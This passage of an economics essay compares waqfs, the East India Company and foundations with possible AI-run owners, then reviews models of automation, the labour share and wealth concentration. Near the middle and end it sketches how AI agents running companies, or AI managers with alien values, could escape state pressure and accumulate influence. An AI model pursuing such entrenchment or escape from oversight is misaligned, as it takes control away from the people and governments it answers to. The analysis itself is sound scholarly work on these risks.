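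*The Provision of Public Goods under Islamic Law* (Kuran, 2001) argues that piety explains only part of the waqf's popularity. Sultans often seized their officials' wealth, but seizing a waqf's property made a sultan look impious. An official who endowed his estate as a waqf could appoint himself caretaker, pay himself a salary, hire his relatives and choose his successor. In return, he usually had to provide something for the public. Only 7% of the Ottoman waqfs registered in the eighteenth century benefited only the founder's family.

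Kuran (2013), in *Institutional Roots of Authoritarian Rule in the Middle East*, reports from statistical samples that waqfs received about 27% of tax revenue in Anatolia, the Asian part of Turkey, in both 1530 and the seventeenth century. Since only about half of the Ottoman treasury's taxes came from land and buildings, he infers that waqfs received at least half the revenue from these. The samples are firmer evidence than the official opinions and reports behind the common estimate that waqfs owned three quarters of the land in Turkey. By the late eighteenth century, waqf kitchens in Istanbul fed up to 30,000 people a day.

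Waqfs had very little political power, although Harrington would have expected owners of this much property to share in government. Kuran attributes this to their rules. A caretaker had to follow the deed and could not combine his waqf's money with another's unless the deed allowed it. The people who used the school or the fountain had no say in his appointment and no right to see the accounts. In 1789 some employees of the Haseki Sultan complex in Jerusalem, which owned 26 villages, asked for a money changer. The caretaker refused because the founder had not provided for one 237 years earlier. Kuran thinks rulers tolerated waqfs partly because rules like these kept them from becoming a threat.

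Other historians have found waqfs more adaptable than this. The managers of one waqf in Algiers enlarged its endowment between the seventeenth and nineteenth centuries by buying, selling and exchanging property. Endowments can also create political power through the people they support. Broadstreet's *Religion and Political Economy in History (Part III)* describes how waqfs paid for Islamic schools and strengthened local religious leaders. Decades later, Islamist parties had more support in places with more waqf investment in the 1960s.

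For centuries, religion protected waqfs fairly well. In the 250 years before 1517, six rulers of Egypt tried to confiscate major waqfs, and judges mostly stopped them. The Ottoman sultan Mehmed II took hundreds of waqf villages in the 1470s to pay for his army and public works, but this caused so much resentment that his son gave the land back.

In the nineteenth century governments finally succeeded in nationalising a great deal of waqf property. Kuran argues that the fixed deeds had by then made waqfs so unsuitable for a modern city that few people would defend them. No founder had provided for piped water in every house or for traffic control. New municipalities, starting with Istanbul's in 1856, took over many of the services waqfs had provided. Western governments encouraged the change, partly because waqfs kept Western citizens from acquiring desirable property.

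### The East India Company

The English East India Company received its royal charter on 31 December 1600 and was mainly a trader for its first century and a half. At first its only soldiers were a few guards at its trading posts. Its forces grew from the 1740s, when the rivalry between Britain and France spread to India. At Buxar in 1764, according to the National Army Museum, about 7,000 Company troops defeated nearly 40,000 enemy soldiers. The next year the Mughal emperor granted the Company the right to collect taxes in Bengal and two neighbouring provinces.

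The Company could now pay soldiers out of Indian taxes and use the soldiers to conquer more land to tax. Hodder Education Magazines' *Clive and Hastings in India* puts its private army at 260,000 men by 1803. Harrington had argued that soldiers obey whoever owns the land that feeds them, and in India the owner was a company with shareholders in London.

The new revenue did not keep the Company solvent. Wars were expensive, and in 1769–70 a famine killed at least a million people in Bengal. The directors nevertheless raised the dividend to 12.5%, and in 1772 they had to ask the British government for a loan. Parliament lent £1.4 million and attached conditions. The Regulating Act of 1773 named a governor-general and a council to run Bengal, and required the directors to show ministers their correspondence about revenue and war.

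The Company still had enough allies to resist stronger measures. A bill of 1783 would have handed its affairs to commissioners chosen by Parliament. The Company lobbied against it, George III told the Lords he would regard anyone who voted for it as his enemy, and the government that had proposed it fell. A milder act passed in 1784 and set up a Board of Control, made up of ministers and advisers, to supervise the Company's political and military business, but it left the directors in charge of trade and most appointments. Henry Dundas, who dominated the Board, did not object to the Company's wealth as long as it was useful. Ingram (1973), in *The role of the Indian Army*, quotes his view that while the Company held India's revenue, it must also pay for military expenses there.

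Parliament ended most of the Company's monopoly on trade with India in 1813 and its monopoly on trade with China in 1833. After that, the Company stopped trading and only governed. In 1857 much of its Bengal Army rebelled. British forces put down the rebellion, and in 1858 Parliament transferred the government of India to the Crown.

From 1833, the East India Company's shareholders were guaranteed a dividend of 10.5% a year from Indian taxes, and in 1874 they received £200 for every £100 of stock. The people who paid those taxes got a different ruler but no more control over how the money was spent.

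### Companies whose owners do not direct them

When a modern company's shares are spread among many owners, it can be unclear who controls it. In *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), the lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means found that 200 companies owned nearly half the assets of all American corporations outside banking. At AT&T, US Steel and the Pennsylvania Railroad, no shareholder owned even 1% of the shares.

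Shareholders elected a company's directors, but few attended the meetings, so managers sent out forms on which shareholders could sign their votes over to a committee the managers had chosen. Most people signed or ignored the form, which meant the managers in effect picked the board that was supposed to supervise them. Berle and Means judged that managers controlled 44% of the 200 companies, with 58% of their combined wealth. Shareholders received income and held legal title to their shares, but others decided what the company did.

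Berle and Means also projected that the 200 largest companies would account for 70% of all corporate activity by 1950 if they kept growing as they had since 1909. The companies did not reach that share. Berle and Means's account of who controlled large companies has held up better, though mainly for the United States and Britain. Rafael La Porta, Florencio Lopez-de-Silanes and Andrei Shleifer studied the largest companies in 27 rich economies in the 1990s and found that only about a third had no dominant shareholder. In the others, a family, the state or another large owner usually held at least a fifth of the votes.

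Even scattered shareholders can sometimes replace directors. In 2021 the investment firm Engine No. 1, which owned about 0.02% of ExxonMobil's shares, persuaded several large funds to support it and won three of the twelve seats on the board. These shareholders had a way to act together, which Hume thought British commoners lacked.

When owners lost control of large companies, American governments tried to make managers more answerable rather than break the companies up. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 forced companies with publicly traded shares to disclose more about their business, and gave a federal regulator power over the forms shareholders used to vote by proxy.

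### Foundations and the 1969 payout rule

A foundation has no shareholders, so nobody outside it can vote out its board, which rich families found useful. Henry Ford and his son Edsel left the Ford Foundation almost 90% of the Ford Motor Company's shares, nearly all of them nonvoting. The family avoided an estate tax with a top rate of 77% and kept control of the company. Ottoman officials had founded waqfs for similar reasons.

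In the 1960s Wright Patman, a Texas congressman, accused foundations of hoarding untaxed money and helping their donors' businesses. Other politicians objected to how foundations spent their money. The Ford Foundation had paid for voter registration in Cleveland before the city elected a Black mayor in 1967, and it gave grants to several of Robert Kennedy's aides after his murder.

The Tax Reform Act of 1969 required private foundations to pay out all their income each year, or a minimum percentage of their assets, initially 6%, if that was more. Since 1981 the requirement has been 5% of assets, regardless of income. The act also taxed foundations' investment income, banned most deals between a foundation and its donors, and generally stopped a foundation and its insiders from together holding more than 20% of a company's voting shares. A Senate committee wanted to end each foundation's tax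 exemption after 40 years, but the full Senate rejected the idea.

The table shows what different payouts would do to an endowment over 50 years if its investments earned 6% a year after inflation and the economy grew by 3%.

| Yearly payout | Size of the endowment | Size relative to the economy |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11 times as large | 2.5 times as large |
| 5% | 1.4 times as large | a third as large |
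| 8% | less than a third as large | a fifteenth as large |

A foundation that pays out 5% of its assets each year can last indefinitely while its share of the economy shrinks, but this depends on its returns. If it earned 10% with the same payout, its share would double.

The payout rule limits how much a foundation can accumulate, but it doesn't affect who decides what the money is for. Henry Ford II, the founder's grandson, resigned from the Ford Foundation's board in 1976, complaining that it was hard to find any trace of capitalism in the work of an organisation funded by the profits of capitalism. The founder of a waqf avoided such drift by fixing its purpose permanently, but this also meant the waqf could not hire a money changer.

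### Why states could curb these owners

Governments usually acted late. More than 250 years passed between the Statute of Mortmain and the dissolution of the monasteries, and 85 between the first act to regulate the East India Company and the end of its rule. Governments also tended to act when they needed money or stood to gain. Henry VIII got land to sell, and the British government got an empire that already had an army and tax collectors. The payout rule of 1969 is an exception, since most of the money it released went to charities.

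Some old institutions kept their property. The Church of England held on to most of its cathedral and parish endowments, and some Oxford and Cambridge colleges still own land they acquired in the Middle Ages. These institutions do not govern anyone, which may be why governments have let them keep their property.

When states did act against these institutions, they worked through the people inside them. Most abbots gave up their monasteries for a pension. In 1539 Henry VIII's officials hanged three abbots who would not cooperate, at Glastonbury, Reading and Colchester. Judges could dismiss the caretaker of a waqf, and the East India Company's shareholders received a guaranteed dividend. The Company also depended on soldiers with loyalties of their own. According to *Sahib*, a history of British soldiers in India, only about 41,000 Europeans lived there in 1837, so the Company relied on Indian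 troops to hold the country, and their rebellion ended its rule.

The East India Company is a strong precedent for the view that governments can contain powerful non-human owners. It commanded one of the largest armies in the world, yet it gave up an empire when Parliament passed an act. Its directors and senior officers were British subjects with families and property in Britain, and the Company existed only because of a charter that Parliament could change.

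The East India Company is also good evidence for a gloomier view, that human beings can hold every post in a company and still fail to control it. Its directors in London repeatedly told their employees in India to avoid expensive conquests. But a letter took about six months to arrive, and the men in India could make fortunes from war, so the conquests continued. Most of the Company's shareholders never saw them. After the famine of 1769–70, Warren Hastings, the governor of Bengal, reported that the Company had collected more tax in 1771 than before the famine, although he estimated that about a third of the population had died.

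Both views fit the evidence, because the state that eventually brought the Company under control had let it rule for decades, and did little for the people it had harmed. The reassuring view also assumes that the state is stronger than the organisation and can put pressure on the people who run it. If AI agents ran a company instead of people, the state would have no leaders to pension off or hang, as it did with abbots. A court could still freeze the company's bank accounts or dissolve it, as long as the court and the police did not depend on the same agents.

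## If machines did most of the work, who would receive the income?

At the end of 2026, people still do most paid work, and AI has spread through businesses without clearly changing what they pay. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, which draws on a Census Bureau survey, reports that 24.6% of US businesses used AI in early October 2026, up from 17.3% the previous November. The rate is higher among large firms, at 40.7% for those with at least 250 employees, according to Willison's *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026), which plots the same survey by firm size. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) found that 53% of US employees use AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% use it daily.

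Few employers have noticed AI affecting jobs. Last winter the Census Bureau asked businesses how AI had changed their total employment over six months, and 2.3% reported an increase, 2.0% a decrease and the rest no change (Tabarrok, 2026, *AI and Employment*). *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity over three years. The executives expected AI to cut jobs at their firms by 0.7% over the next three years, while employees expected it to add 0.5%.

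AI agents may still make too many mistakes to work alone. Epoch AI, a research group, tests models on its staff's own tasks, such as designing a graphic or planning a research project. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models met 65% of the requirements in October. One of them, GPT-6 Astra, ran an experiment that gave other models so little room to answer that 22% of runs produced nothing, then reported this as a finding about those models. A human would have had to catch the error. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the best score rose to 82% in November, but none of six models met Epoch's standard for an employee. The researchers had dropped basic chart-making from the test because a model could already do it, so the results understate how much of the staff's work AI can take over.

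Figures on what AI agents buy and sell are much less reliable. Salesforce, a business software company, estimated that AI and agents influenced $67 billion of online sales in the week around Black Friday 2025, about a fifth of all orders worldwide. But this includes purchases that shoppers chose and made themselves after seeing a recommendation. Payment records do not usually show whether a person or an agent chose the purchase, so there is no reliable total for agents' purchases. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that nearly 2 billion agents could soon exist, but this is an upper estimate of how many could run, and most might never spend anything.

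The labour share, by contrast, has a long record. It fell to 52.8% of US business output outside farming in spring 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. In late 1960 it was 66.2%, according to Phillips's *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (2026). Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) uses a different measure, employees' pay and benefits as a share of all US income, and puts it at 49.6% in the third quarter. This measure is lower partly because it leaves out what self-employed people earn from their own work.

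AI did not start this decline. The labour share began to fall in 2001, according to a Federal Reserve official's speech covered in EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026), and few businesses used modern AI until the 2020s. AI may have contributed to the latest drop, but the figures can't separate its effect from those of other causes, such as higher profit margins.

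None of these numbers measures how much of the economy's work machines do. A firm counts as an AI user whether it has automated one email or its whole accounts department. The labour share includes a chief executive's salary and does not show who owns the capital that earns the rest. Economists have to rely on models to work out what would happen if machines did far more of the work.

### How easily machines replace people

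The standard starting point is a production function with a constant elasticity of substitution. It relates output *Y* to capital *K* and labour *L*:

*Y* = [*a* × *K*^((σ − 1)/σ) + (1 − *a*) × *L*^((σ − 1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ − 1))

Here *a*, a number between 0 and 1, sets the weight of capital in production, and σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily capital can replace labour. If wages rise by 10% relative to the cost of equipment and firms respond by using about 20% more equipment per worker, σ is about 2. If firms need almost exactly one machine per worker whatever the relative costs, σ is close to zero. This formula does not work when σ is exactly 1, so economists use a simpler one in which the shares never change.

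Suppose firms compete, so that they pay for each machine and each hour of work what the last one adds to output. Then:

capital income ÷ labour income = [*a*/(1 − *a*)] × (*K*/*L*)^((σ − 1)/σ)

In this example, capital starts with a third of all income, so the ratio on the left is one half. Capital per worker then rises a hundredfold. If σ is 0.5, the exponent is −1, so the ratio falls to 0.5 ÷ 100, or 0.005, and capital's share drops to about 0.5%. If σ is 2, the exponent is one half, so the ratio rises by a factor of √100, or 10, to 5. Capital then receives five sixths of income, or about 83%. The table also shows the effects on output and wages.

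| Elasticity | Capital share after the rise | Output per worker | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5% | 1.5 times as high | 2.2 times as high |
| 1 | 33% | 4.6 times | 4.6 times |
| 2 | 83% | 16 times | 4 times |
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 98% | 34 times | unchanged |

With an elasticity of 2, workers end up with a sixth of all income instead of two thirds, but their wages quadruple. They do better than workers in the first row, who receive almost all the income in a much poorer economy. The labour share can therefore collapse, leaving workers with less relative power but a comfortable life. In this model, extra capital alone never reduces wages, even when machines and people are perfect substitutes. Wages can fall only if something else changes, for example if machines become able to do tasks that only people could do before.

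### Was Piketty wrong about the past and right about the future?

Thomas Piketty argued in *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) that wealth tends to concentrate because rich people save more and earn higher returns, until a war or a spendthrift heir interrupts this. Incomes become ever more unequal as a result only if capital's share of income holds steady or rises as capital accumulates. Piketty thought it did, and estimated the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor at 1.3 to 1.6. An elasticity above 1 means that capital's share rises as capital accumulates relative to labor.

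In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argue that he was wrong about history. A carpenter has little use for a third hammer, so when capital piles up faster than workers, each machine earns less and each worker earns more. Trammell and Patel offer several kinds of evidence that capital and labour have worked this way:

- A review by Michael Knoblach and colleagues gathered 2,419 estimates of the elasticity from 77 studies. Its range for the United States was 0.45 to 0.87.
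- Among countries with equally advanced technology, those with more capital per worker tend to have smaller capital shares.
- Inventors mostly try to save labour. If an economy had 100 workers and 1,000 robots that did the same work, making the robots 1% better would be worth ten times as much as making the workers 1% better. That inventors focus on labour suggests robots can't yet take its place.
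- Growth in the richest countries has been steady for a long time. If machines could already make more machines with little human help, each improvement would have sped growth up for good.

Piketty relied on evidence from mid-twentieth-century Britain and France, where capital was scarce relative to output but its share of income dipped. If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor were below one, scarcity should have raised that share. Trammell and Patel answer that governments regulated capital unusually heavily in those years, and that the pattern reverses in Matthew Rognlie's calculations, which leave out housing and adjust for wear and tear and changing prices.

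On balance, the evidence favours the view that the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour has been below one, but not every estimate agrees. In a 2014 paper, Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman compared countries where equipment had become cheaper at different rates and estimated it at about 1.25. The fall in the US labour share since 2001 also needs explaining, because with an elasticity below one, more capital should have raised that share. Automation of particular tasks and higher profit margins could each have outweighed this effect.

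Past studies measured machines that needed people to operate, repair and direct them. Full automation would remove that need, so Trammell and Patel do not extrapolate from those studies. They predict that robots would then stay useful however many there were, and that the share of income going to their owners would approach 100%. Their definition of full automation is slightly looser than machines doing every valuable task more cheaply than people. It requires only that capital is abundant and that every product could be made without labour or has a close substitute that could. Under this definition, people might still work and even earn high wages.

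Most of that income would not reach most households if ownership stayed as it is. The richest 1% of American households own 54% of the publicly traded shares held by American households, and the poorest half own 1%. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own.

### Must the labour share fall to zero?

The economist Brian Albrecht accepts that AI could make it easy to substitute machines for people and greatly raise capital's share of income. But in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), he points out that this share need not reach 100%. It would do so only if machines were perfect substitutes for people in everything, or if capital kept growing faster than labour without limit.

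Capital grows without limit only if investing in one more machine is always worthwhile. The machine's yearly return has to cover its yearly loss in value plus what savers require for waiting, which Albrecht puts at 3–5%. If the return drops below that total, people stop adding to the capital stock.

The hundredfold increase in the table above would be hard to reach. Suppose the elasticity is 2 and capital is initially worth three years of output. If capital receives a third of income, it earns about 11% a year before wear and tear. After a hundredfold increase, it would earn only 4.4%. If machines lose 5% of their value a year and savers want a further 3% return, investment would stop being worthwhile once the capital stock had roughly tripled, when capital's share of income would be about 46%. For that share to reach 83% or more, AI would have to make capital more productive as well as a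 better replacement for labour.

Albrecht also thinks that progress partly defeats itself, because a computer chip loses value when a better one comes out, even if it still works. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value a year and savers want 3%, the return has to stay above 33% forever. He therefore thinks Trammell and Patel skipped a possible intermediate outcome, in which capital's share rises to 50%, 60% or 70% and then levels off.

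The point about obsolescence is weaker than it seems. Chips lose value quickly because the same money soon buys a better one. That hurts whoever owns the old chip, but it lets the economy add computing power faster for each dollar saved, and workers compete with the total amount of useful machinery. Albrecht's more general warning is stronger, because energy, land or minerals could run short and lower the return on extra machines long before capital received all income.

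For people who live on wages, the disagreement matters less than it seems. If capital's share of income levelled off at 80%, as Albrecht thinks possible, anyone who owned no capital would depend on the remaining 20%.

### When machines can do almost everything

The production function treats labour as one thing that capital replaces more or less easily. Another approach is to divide work into tasks and identify which ones machines can do. Suppose one unit of a product takes 100 steps to make, each step takes a person or a machine one hour, and people can work 1,000 hours in total.

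| Steps machines can do | Machine-hours available | Units made | Pay for 100 hours of human work | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 10 | 1 unit | 100% |
| 50 | 10,000 | 20 | 2 units | 100% |
| 90 | 10,000 | 100 | 10 units | 100% |
| 99 | 10,000 | 110 | 1 unit | 9% |
| 99 | 100,000 | 1,000 | 100 units | 100% |
| 100 | 100,000 | 1,010 | 1 unit | 1% |

In the first three rows, human hours run out before machine-hours do, so some machines stand idle and earn nothing while firms bid for workers. In the fourth row, machines can do nine more steps, but the number of machines is unchanged. The work that only people can do no longer fills their time, so they spend most of it on steps that machines could also do, and earn what a machine earns. With ten times as many machines, people become scarce again and their pay rises a hundredfold. When machines can also do the last step,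 pay falls by 99%, although output rises slightly.

Real industries are less rigid than this, and the labour share would not jump between 100% and 9%. But the example contains the main ideas in the research on full automation.

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, describes a race like the one between the fourth and fifth rows. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do every task people can. Korinek and Suh rank tasks by complexity and assume that machines master ever more complex ones. If the supply of still more complex tasks is large enough, wages can rise forever. If human tasks have a maximum complexity, machines eventually reach it and wages collapse. Their simulations cover a business-as-usual path and two paths to AGI, one taking 20 years and the other five.

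In Korinek and Suh's model, wages can start falling well before full automation if machines become able to do new tasks faster than investors build machines. A shortage of an input in fixed supply, such as minerals, would deepen the fall. Automating research could help, because faster innovation may raise the returns to labour as well as capital. The model doesn't show which path the world is on. The finite capacity of human brains is a reason to expect a limit to the complexity of the tasks people can do, but it doesn't indicate when machines will reach that limit.

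The optimistic argument corresponds to the fifth row. As machines make most things cheap, people spend a growing part of their budgets on whatever still takes human time. William Baumol, an American economist, noticed in the 1960s that a string quartet takes as many musicians as it did in Beethoven's day, so concerts become expensive compared with factory goods. Similarly, tractors and fertiliser made farms much more productive, but people did not want to eat proportionally more, so spending moved to other things. Trammell and Patel agree that if labour remained essential for some important products, AI could raise the labour share.

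They doubt that this would last. If the economy keeps growing and labour keeps a fixed share of it, wages keep growing too, and so does the reward for inventing a machine that does the remaining tasks. The argument is persuasive for tasks that a machine could do in principle, but less so where customers are paying for a human, as with athletes and perhaps priests or therapists. Such jobs would keep the labour share up only if people spent a growing share of their income on them. A fan who pays to see human runners may still spend most of her money on machine-made goods.

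In *We Won't Be Missed* (2025), the economist Pascual Restrepo analyses what happens to human work once AI can do all of it given enough computing power. He distinguishes "bottleneck" work, which has to expand for the economy to keep growing, from "supplementary" work, which does not. As computing power becomes more plentiful, the economy automates all the bottleneck work. People may keep some supplementary jobs, but growth no longer depends on human work, and labour's share of income tends towards zero.

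In Restrepo's model, wages settle at the value of the computing power needed to do the same work, rather than tending towards zero. If doing a bookkeeper's work for a year takes computing power that would earn $20,000 elsewhere, an employer will pay her up to $20,000. A better program that needs a tenth as much computing power would cut this to $2,000, unless computing power had meanwhile become more valuable in other uses. Stewart reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any other transformative technology, which lowers the most an employer would pay a person for any job AI can already do.

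### Why comparative advantage does not guarantee a living wage

A common reply to fears about automation is that people will always have a comparative advantage in something. Comparative advantage depends on how much of one thing a producer gives up to make another. The economist David Ricardo used this principle in 1817 to explain why Portugal should trade with England even if Portugal could make both wine and cloth with less labour.

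Suppose an AI system on a rented chip can write 100 reports or check 50 invoices in an hour, while a clerk can write one report or check two invoices. The AI system is better at both, but it gives up two reports for every invoice it checks, while the clerk gives up only half a report. Both sides gain if the clerk checks invoices at any price between half a report and two reports per invoice. At the top price she earns four reports an hour, four times what she could write herself.

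Whether she can live on four reports an hour depends on what a report is worth. If the chip rents for $1 an hour, a report costs one cent, so she earns at most four cents an hour. Under Ricardo's principle, she is still better off than if she had not traded, but the principle doesn't determine how much food her gains will buy.

The blogger Noah Smith, in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024), argues that wages could still stay high because computing power is limited and has better uses. If a chip that can check 50 invoices an hour could earn $1,000 an hour in drug research, nobody would use it to check invoices for less than $20 each, so a clerk who checks two an hour could earn up to $40 an hour. The argument works as long as chips remain scarce relative to their valuable uses, but it becomes much weaker if factories can make almost unlimited numbers of them.

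Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at Epoch AI, argued in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025) that limits on land and other fixed resources could push wages below what people need to live on. In the 100-step example, pay never falls below one unit for 100 hours, because people can always make that much without machines. This assumes that they have a workshop and materials. If machines earn more than people do from the same land and energy, the machines' owners can pay more for that land and energy, and people's rent and food may cost more than they earn from their work.

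Horses are the usual example of why comparative advantage does not guarantee a living. The United States had over 20 million of them around 1915 and about 3 million by 1960. A horse could still pull a cart, and so it had a comparative advantage in pulling carts, but its work was no longer worth its feed and stabling. The comparison is imperfect because people can own land, vote and claim benefits, which horses could not, but none of these protections comes from comparative advantage.

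Wages can fall without full automation. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) models an economy with three kinds of worker. As AI improves, the wages of those who help to build it grow faster than total output. The wages of doctors, teachers and others whom AI helps but does not replace keep pace with output. Translators and routine coders, who compete directly with AI, keep working, but the falling price of AI lowers their wages in absolute terms while the economy grows. Because the economy gains overall, a government could tax the winners and leave everyone better off. In the basic version of the model, however, all income ultimately goes to workers, including those who make the AI, so it can't predict how much would go to owners of capital.

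### What income shares leave out about control

We could forecast the labour share perfectly and still not know who would control resources. If 90% of income went to capital, it might go to every citizen through pension funds, to a few families, or to a state that spent it as it pleased. In the Gulf monarchies, citizens already live well on income they do not work for, but they have little say over where it comes from.

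Some income goes to people who make none of the decisions, and AI agents could run half the companies in a country without receiving any of its national income. When Andon Labs' AI agent ran a café in Stockholm, the accounts recorded wages, rent and takings like any other café's, and would not have shown who had chosen the suppliers.

The elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is a better guide than the labour share to how much damage workers could do by stopping work. In the Iranian oil strikes of 1978, wages were a tiny part of what the oil earned, but the strikers shut off most of the country's exports. If the elasticity is one or less, output falls to zero without workers, however small their share of income, but if it is above one, the economy can go on without them. With an elasticity of 2 and capital's share at a third, a complete strike would cut output by 89%. After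 the hundredfold rise in capital, the same strike would cut it by 31%, which a determined government might endure. The strike would do less damage even though wages in this example have quadrupled.

Trammell and Patel distinguish income from "real power". They argue that people can have such power because production depends on them or because they can destroy things that others value. The power to destroy could remain widespread even after production no longer depended on people. AI might even spread it further, for example by helping more people engineer a virus. Trammell and Patel do not want anyone to be able to devastate the world, but they think a society could find safer ways to keep influence over laws and resources widely shared.

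A *Gradual Disempowerment* co-author replied in a comment that biological weapons threaten people far more than a state that runs on machines. If ordinary people did have this kind of power over their governments, a government that cared only about its own survival would have a reason to want fewer of them free.

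## Would people's share of the world's wealth shrink over time?

Suppose machines did nearly all the work, nearly all income went to their owners, and people owned 99% of everything. Whether people still owned 99% a century later would depend on how much they and the non-human owners each saved and earned. The AI researcher Paul Christiano described the simplest version of this problem in *Machine intelligence and capital accumulation* (2014).

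### Christiano's model

In the model, the world uses today's resources to produce tomorrow's, and whoever controls some resources also controls what those resources produce. If every owner reinvests everything, the economy grows and all shares stay the same. If some owners spend part of their income, their share shrinks until the owners who reinvest the most hold nearly everything. Someone who acquired 1% of the world's resources and reinvested it all could expect to keep at least 1% for a very long time.

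Christiano thinks this has never been true. The distribution of wealth a thousand years ago seems to have had little predictable effect on the world today. His explanation is that people are the most important resource, and no owner can really control the next generation of them. He gives four reasons why the model fails:

- Children do not reliably share the values of the generation before them.
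- Most income is wages, so someone with 1% of the world's capital receives only about 0.3% of what the world produces.
- Governments tax large fortunes or confiscate them.
- Owners die, and the managers who take over want somewhat different things.

Wages alone have a large effect. If everyone saved the same fraction of their income, an owner who started with 1% of the world's capital and earned no wage would hold 0.2% by the time the world's total had grown tenfold.

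Christiano expects machine intelligence to reverse all four. Owners could choose the values of new machines. Someone with 1% of the capital would own about 1% of the machine workers and collect their earnings. A loyal AI manager could stay in charge indefinitely. Machine intelligences might also win political representation in some countries, and a group that controlled 1% of them would then have no particular reason to expect politics to reduce its share.

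The political argument is the weakest of these. If voting were limited to people, and most of them owned little, they would have good reason to tax the largest owners. The argument about values depends on owners being able to control AI systems' goals, which developers can't yet do reliably. Christiano warns that much influence could pass to machines with alien values during the transition. His model gives a reason to think shares could freeze afterwards, but it doesn't predict who would hold them.

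### Would money matter more?

Rudolf Laine, who later co-wrote *The Intelligence Curse*, argued that money would matter more once AI had made almost everything cheap, though some people expect it to stop mattering. Today rich people often struggle to turn money into results, because results depend on talented people, who are rare, hard to recognise and often devoted to goals of their own. Jeff Bezos's rocket company, Blue Origin, started two years before SpaceX and had more money for most of its history, but fell far behind. If AI systems had the talent, anyone with enough money could run as many copies of the best one as they liked, and people with talent but no money would lose their usual way of getting ahead.

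Scott Alexander argues in *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World...* that everyone would have roughly equally good AI investment advisers and earn the same return, so the distribution of wealth would stay much the same however fast the economy grew.

Alexander gives eight reasons to doubt this. He thinks it pretty likely that governments would tax great fortunes, because voters who tolerate billionaires for the sake of economic growth might not tolerate immortal ones who do no work. He expects dividing fortunes among many heirs, which broke up many estates in the past, to have less effect, because some owners would not divide theirs.

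He also shows how much saving could matter. Suppose everyone received a basic income of $50,000 and investments grew a thousandfold in a year. Someone who invested half of the first payment would have $25 million a year later, while a neighbour who spent it all would have only the next $50,000. The widest gap might then be between people who were alive at the start and people born later.

In *Open Thread 415*, from January 2026, Alexander added that people with a tiny share of wealth could still live comfortably. If the economy grew a hundredfold, $25,000 in shares would become $2.5 million. To keep people with no savings as well off as they are today, charity and government would have to redistribute only about 1% of all wealth. In the United States, they already redistribute more than a quarter of income.

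That is reassuring about goods the economy can make more of, but less so about land. The quarter of Americans who have no wealth would depend entirely on redistribution, because they have no assets that could grow.

### Why the most patient owner can end up with everything

Equal returns keep shares constant only if everyone also saves at the same rate. In a 1928 paper on saving, the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey conjectured that if people differed in patience, society would divide into two classes, "the thrifty enjoying bliss and the improvident at the subsistence level".

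Becker (1980), in *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model...*, proved the conjecture. Each household in the model has its own rate of impatience, which is the yearly return at which it would keep its wealth constant. It saves when capital earns more than this and runs down its wealth when capital earns less. Households can't borrow.

Suppose one household discounts the future at 3% and another at 5%. When capital is scarce and earns 6%, both save. As capital accumulates, its return falls. Once the return is below 5%, the second household starts to spend down its capital. The first keeps saving until the return reaches 3%, and by then the second has only its wages. Becker proved that in the model's only constant long-run state, the most patient household owns all the capital and everyone else lives on wages.

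Later economists found exceptions in versions of the model where time moves in steps. In some of these, the impatient households never permanently run out of capital. *On Ramsey's conjecture* (Mitra and Sorger, 2013) showed that these exceptions disappear if time is continuous, as in Ramsey's paper. In that case, the most patient household owns everything after a finite time.

In Becker's model, the impatient households end up without capital and live on wages. If full automation by AI drove wages below the cost of living, they could no longer support themselves. But full automation might also keep the return on capital from falling as machines accumulated. An impatient household that spent less than its returns could then grow richer forever, even as its share of all wealth shrank towards zero.

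Households in these models live forever, and their preferences never change. A foundation or an AI agent could come much closer to this than a human family, whose fortune eventually passes to someone less careful with it.

### When accuracy beats patience

A patient owner's share of wealth can still shrink if they invest badly. Suppose one asset pays only in wet years and another pays only in dry years, and 60% of years are wet. Each year, Anna puts 60% of her money into the first asset and 40% into the second, while Ben splits his equally. A wet year multiplies the ratio of her wealth to his by 0.6 ÷ 0.5, or 1.2, and a dry year multiplies it by 0.4 ÷ 0.5, or 0.8. Asset prices don't affect this ratio because both investors pay the same prices. After 100 years, 60 of them wet, the ratio has grown by a factor of 1.2^60 × 0.8^40, or about 7.5.

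Anna is following the Kelly rule, which maximises the long-run growth rate of wealth. Here that means dividing her money according to the true probabilities. Someone who put everything into the wet-year asset could have higher expected wealth, but would lose everything in the first dry year. *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025) studies competing learning agents in a market of this kind. If only one agent invests by the true probabilities, its share of the wealth tends to 100%.

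A higher saving rate can outweigh better forecasts, though. If Anna forecasts better than Ben but keeps 95% of her wealth invested each year while he keeps 98% of his, her wealth relative to his falls by two thirds over the same century.

*If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) proves a general version of this result. If markets are complete, meaning that investors can trade claims on every possible event, then whether investors keep any wealth in the long run depends only on their patience and the accuracy of their beliefs, not on their taste for risk.

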